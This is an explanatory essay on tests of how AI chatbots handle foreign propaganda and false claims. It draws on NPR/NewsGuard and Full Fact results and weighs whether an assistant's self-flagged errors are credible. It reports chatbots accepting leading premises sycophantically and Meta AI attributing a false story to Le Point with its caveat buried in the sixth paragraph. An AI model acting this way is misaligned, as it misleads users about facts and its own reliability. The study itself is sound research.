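NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in mid-July. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral (such as "did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

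The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The standard was strict, because an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR also found that chatbots left stories entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but that the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories they covered, while Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs.

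Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published less reassuring results in August 2026. Since February, its reporters had asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their own fact-check, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Full Fact didn't report the number of correct answers, so its results don't provide an error rate.

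At least 27 of the 33 errors listed from before Full Fact published its articles concerned pictures or videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. All three answered correctly after Full Fact published its article on the picture, but the list also includes six errors from after publication.

Google objected that Full Fact used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were already online, so the result doesn't show how Gemini's website would have answered before then. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel. It added that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the image or video files, which could explain some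 of the errors about pictures.

A third comparison, a study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand that Glauser describes, used community notes as the standard. Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21 to 28 percent of the posts that notes had marked as misleading. The notes may be wrong in some of these cases. The figure also covers only posts with a critical note, so it doesn't show how often the two assistants rate accurate posts as false.

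### Why the tests disagree

The age of the claims is probably one of the main reasons. Full Fact asked its first question before its own fact-check existed. In He and colleagues' experiments, all the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbot had instructions to cite such sites. So when assistants give a verdict, they are partly relaying work that people have already done. Martel told Glauser that AI is useful against often-repeated myths but has no existing body of information about unfolding events.

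If platforms or users replaced fact-checkers with assistants, the assistants would lose some of the articles that make them accurate. Renault and colleagues observed that Community Notes submissions fell substantially around the time Grok's fact-checking account launched on X in March 2025. The timing alone doesn't prove that Grok caused the fall.

Error rates also depend on which claims are tested. Wack, a researcher whom NPR interviewed, found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Propaganda campaigns can create these conditions by filling the web with articles on a topic that few reliable outlets cover. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that debunked one. Google called the test's questions "rare", and if most users ask about better-covered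 subjects, their answers will contain fewer such errors.

Leading questions can also change the score, because a sycophantic assistant may accept the question's premise. Suppose an assistant debunks 85 percent of false stories when the question is neutral and 65 percent when it is leading. It would score 85 percent on a test with only neutral questions, but 75 percent on a test with equal numbers of both. Leading questions don't always mislead assistants, though. When NPR and NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all the chatbots rejected the premise.

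The language of the question may also matter. When asked in English how many people had signed a petition for the Taiwanese president's resignation, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When asked a similar question in Mandarin, the Chinese assistant DeepSeek cited a Russian state outlet to support the claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed, NewsGuard reported. These were different assistants, so language may not fully explain the difference.

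Testers define failure differently, so a headline figure for "failed answers" means little without the definition. In Forum AI's test, the failure rate for election answers rises from nearly 36 percent when only factual errors count to 90 percent when bias and poor choice of sources count too, according to Bloomberg Government.

### When the assistant judges its own text

A fact-checker who labels a post didn't write it and has no stake in it. An assistant that flags its own sentence lacks this independence. The company that trains the assistant may lose users if the assistant admits too many errors. The assistant may also be unable to see the error, because whatever made it write the false sentence can also make it judge the sentence true.

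Let *s* be the share of errors that come from a fault shared by the writer and the checker, such as a false belief learned in training or an outdated page that both rely on. The checker misses all of these. Let *m* be the share of the other errors that it misses through ordinary carelessness. Then:

share of errors left unflagged = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

If *s* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.2, the checker misses 60 percent of the errors. A more careful check that halves *m* still misses 55 percent. A different checker that shares only a fifth of the faults misses 36 percent, even with *m* still at 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they show that greater care can't make up for a lack of independence when most errors come from shared faults.

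Asking the same assistant to check again can still help with careless errors. Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better answer when a user asks it to look at the evidence again. This advice comes from an experienced user rather than an experiment, and it may not apply to errors the assistant makes every time.

One counterargument is that admitting a weakness can be especially credible. A seller who points out a scratch on a car gives up some of the price, so the buyer has good reason to believe it. Likewise, an assistant that says "I couldn't confirm this date" makes its answer less impressive. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges reduced agreement with the assistant, which fits this argument, but the experiment didn't compare them with the same hedges from an outside checker.

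The argument has two limits. First, an admission is credible only if it could hurt the company making it. In Do and colleagues' experiments, marking the reliability of every phrase raised trust in the system, so a company might add marks to make its product look honest. A standing disclaimer is even less damaging, since every competitor has one and it concedes no particular error. Second, an admission supports only the flags that appear, and doesn't prove that unflagged statements are correct.

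Self-flagging can also fail because the assistant puts the warning too late in its answer. In NPR's test, Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as a report by the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention that official confirmation was missing until the sixth paragraph. Wack said such caveats are better than nothing but doubted their value when they follow several paragraphs of disinformation. An outside label would at least appear beside the claim, where its issuer put it.

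### Ways to restore independence

A company could have a separate model check each answer before the user sees it. This is the quickest option and can cover every sentence, but models from different companies often share faults. In at least 12 of the 33 errors Full Fact listed from before publication, models from two or more companies made the same mistake. The outdated Arizona ballot deadline was another shared mistake. In the other 21 cases on Full Fact's list, a model from another company might have caught the error, although it could also have been unsure or wrong in a different way.

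The checker would be more independent if it also used different evidence. A second model that reads the same outdated page will probably approve the same wrong deadline, but one that must consult the current statute might not. He and colleagues found that people respond to a chatbot's verdict on someone else's headline. Their experiments don't show how people respond when one model corrects another's answer, or whether users would see a checker from the same company as independent.

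Outside auditors are independent of the companies, but they rate the assistant as a whole. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The first report, which covers 22 questions, found many reliable answers. But some models presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

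A score like this can help people choose an assistant or decide which subjects to double-check, but it doesn't identify which sentences in an answer are wrong. Full Fact tested the models but didn't test how users react to the scores. The closest evidence comes from NewsGuard's site ratings, which had no detectable average effect on users.

Audits may do more good by putting pressure on companies. After NPR shared Bing's failures with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for those questions, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. That doesn't show that either company's answers to similar questions improved. To find out, an auditor would need to keep some questions secret and use them in a later test.

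Researchers have tested user-written notes on social media platforms with good results, but the notes are hard to transfer to an AI assistant because no crowd sees each answer. They would suit AI search summaries better, since many people searching for the same thing may see similar text. DuckDuckGo asks users to flag bad answers and says it fixes them continuously, but an unannounced fix doesn't reach people who have already read the error. A visible note could warn later readers while the company works on a correction.

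Martel suggests combining the issuers. An assistant could send human fact-checkers breaking news and claims it can't verify, and users could rate the verdicts it issues on its own. X's community notes already divide the work between software and people. For an assistant, the human share would have to be small, perhaps limited to questions that thousands of people ask on the same day.

None of these studies compared a flag from the assistant with the same flag from someone else. An experiment could show everyone the same answer with the same sentence flagged, but attribute the flag to the assistant, another company's model, a fact-checking charity or a group of users. Participants would rate how much they believed the flagged sentence and an unflagged false one. If an admission is more credible because it goes against the assistant's interest, the assistant's own flag should lower belief in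 the flagged sentence the most. If readers value independence, the outside flags should lower it more, but they might also raise belief in the unflagged error, because readers could assume that a more trustworthy checker had approved it.
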